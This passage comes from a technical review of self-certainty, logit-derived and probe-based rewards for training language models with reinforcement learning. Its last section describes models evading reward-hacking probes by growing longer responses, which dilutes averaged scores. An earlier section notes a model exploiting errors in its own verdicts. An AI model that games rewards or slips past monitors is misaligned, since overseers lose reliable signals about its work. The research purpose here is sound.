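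Other simple changes helped less than SIF. Intuitor finished its run on MATH at 15.1% accuracy when 40% of answers were discarded at random. In a separate comparison, final accuracy was 65.2% with only the 550-token minimum, 62.7% with Intuitor and 72.7% with SIF.

Lu and colleagues also report that the answers SIF keeps for training are 2 to 5 points more accurate than the full set of answers. But the kept answers include those with a reward of 0, so their higher accuracy doesn't show that SIF rewards the correct ones.

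### Stopping early and training on less

The simplest fix is to stop before accuracy falls. Jin and colleagues used self-certainty training as a warm-up, then trained for 40 steps with rewards for passing tests. A model that switched after 50 steps of warm-up reached 15.1% on LiveCodeBench, about the same as one trained on test results from the start (15.4%). Models that switched after 80 and 105 steps reached only 12.5% and 12.0%. A short warm-up may therefore reduce the work of writing tests, but it doesn't produce a better model than training on test results alone.

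Jin and colleagues conclude that models that switch late can't recover, but their results support this mainly for self-certainty. Switching after 105 steps instead of 50 lowered the result only from 15.1% to 14.8% with token-level entropy, and from 14.6% to 14.2% with the reward for a large gap between the two most probable tokens.

Small training sets also help prevent collapse. When He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on sets of different sizes, training didn't collapse with 32 or 128 problems but consistently collapsed with 512 or more. Accuracy on other problems improved even when they chose 32 training problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model can't have learned correct solutions from those rewards, so the gain probably comes from more regular output or from sharpening that carries over to other problems. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, training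 on the 279 LiveCodeBench problems themselves slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

The time until collapse may predict how much a model gains from later training on correct answers. He et al. measure it with the Model Collapse Step, the step at which the reward's accuracy drops below 1%. Among seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from that training, and the test took 5.6 times fewer tokens than the training did. Measuring the reward's accuracy requires correct answers, although He et al. say their method needs none. The seven values also fall into two clusters, 14–22 steps and 112–195 steps, so the result may mostly reflect a difference between two groups of models.

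### Anchoring the signal to something outside it

Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data Approximates More*, combine self-certainty with a small number of verified solutions. Their method, HyTuning, decides how much to trust self-certainty by checking whether confidence in the final answer builds up during the reasoning:

$$P = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\; \log p(\hat y \mid o_{\le t}) - \log p(\hat y \mid o_{\le t-1})\big)$$

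Here $\hat y$ is the model's final answer and $o_{\le t}$ is its first $t$ steps of reasoning. If confidence goes from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9, $P$ is 0.60. When $P$ is low, the model learns mostly from the verified solution instead. However, the formula counts only increases, so confidence that swings from 0.2 to 0.8, back to 0.2 and up to 0.8 gets a higher $P$ of 0.92. This fits what the researchers found when four experts rated the reasoning: a low $P$ identifies poorly supported reasoning, though a high $P$ doesn't guarantee good reasoning.

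With few verified solutions, Qwen2.5-3B trained with HyTuning averaged 54.1% accuracy across three cybersecurity benchmarks and one of general knowledge, compared with 49.4% for Intuitor and 47.8% for learning from the solutions alone. With the full set of solutions, HyTuning (56.7%) did no better than ordinary training on correct answers (57.0%).

Another option is to reward a specific check instead of general certainty. In a study by He and colleagues, models combined given numbers to reach a target, then judged whether their own solution was correct, and this verdict served as the reward. It worked much better than a reward for confidence, and Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Early in training, the model began to exploit errors in the verdicts, but the reward's accuracy then recovered. Checking a sum is much easier than finding one, which probably explains much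 of the success, and few judgements of an essay are as easy to check.

### A reward derived from logits

*Generalist Reward Models: Found Inside Large Language Models* (Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the bolder claim that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general measure of quality. According to a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the proof assumes that the training text comes from near-optimal experts. It also assumes that writing is a series of decisions in which choosing a token always leads to the same next state, the text so far plus that token.

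Under these assumptions, a token's logit represents its long-term value to the expert, including the value of everything that could follow. To find the reward for the token alone, one subtracts the value of what follows. *LC-ERD* (2026), which uses the same kind of derivation, writes this as

$$r(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - \gamma\, V(s_{t+1}), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}$$

where $s_t$ is the text so far, $a_t$ the next token, $Q$ the logit and $\gamma$ the weight on future rewards. The log-probability of a token is $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$. If $\gamma = 1$ and the value at the end is zero, the values in the middle cancel when one adds up the rewards for a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

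$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) = \log p(y \mid x) + V(s_1)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer. Ranking answers by this reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by total log-probability. This total is the fluency measure without the averaging, and it has the same bias toward short answers that He and colleagues saw when they rewarded the probability of the whole answer.

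Training on the reward also sharpens the model. With the usual penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the original model, the best new probability of each answer is proportional to $p^{1+1/\beta}$, where $p$ is its original probability. If $\beta = 1$, two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 move to 0.69 and 0.31.

The derivation depends mostly on its assumption about experts. If the training text includes forum posts and weak essays, the model has learned how people write, good or bad, and the derivation treats a common mistake as an expert's choice. A defender could reply that the model adapts to context, so its probabilities will resemble an expert's if the prompt presents the text as expert work. The method could also score the verdict "good" instead of the essay, but with a one-token verdict, this amounts to reading the judge's output probabilities.

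*LC-ERD* argues that the recovered reward is unique because it is the smallest one that explains the training text. Being the smallest distinguishes it from the many other rewards that fit the same text, but doesn't make it a measure of quality.

### Probes as training rewards

A probe could provide a reward that its designers have checked against quality labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained models on preference labels from a probe, but those labels were fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, the probe has to score new answers as the model changes.

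*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes early experiments with simple probes for detecting reward hacking, in which a model's answers earn a reward without doing the task properly. The probes read either the last token or an average over all tokens. They were very sensitive to response length, and the model easily evaded them as its responses grew longer during training.

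A longer response can lower the average score by diluting the tokens that show signs of cheating. If 20 such tokens each score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.2 in a response of 100 tokens and 0.02 in one of 1,000. The researchers therefore switched to a probe that gives most weight to the tokens with the strongest signs, which they describe as robust to length. Of five layers, they chose the one with the highest AUC on held-out examples, but this doesn't test the probe on the answers that training produces.

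Detecting cheating is also a narrower task than judging quality. A more direct test would be to train a model with a quality probe's score as the reward, and have people rate new answers at regular intervals to see whether the probe's scores still match their ratings. Reading the activations from a frozen copy of the original model would help, because training then couldn't raise the score by changing the activations without changing the text. The model could still learn to produce text that the probe overrates.
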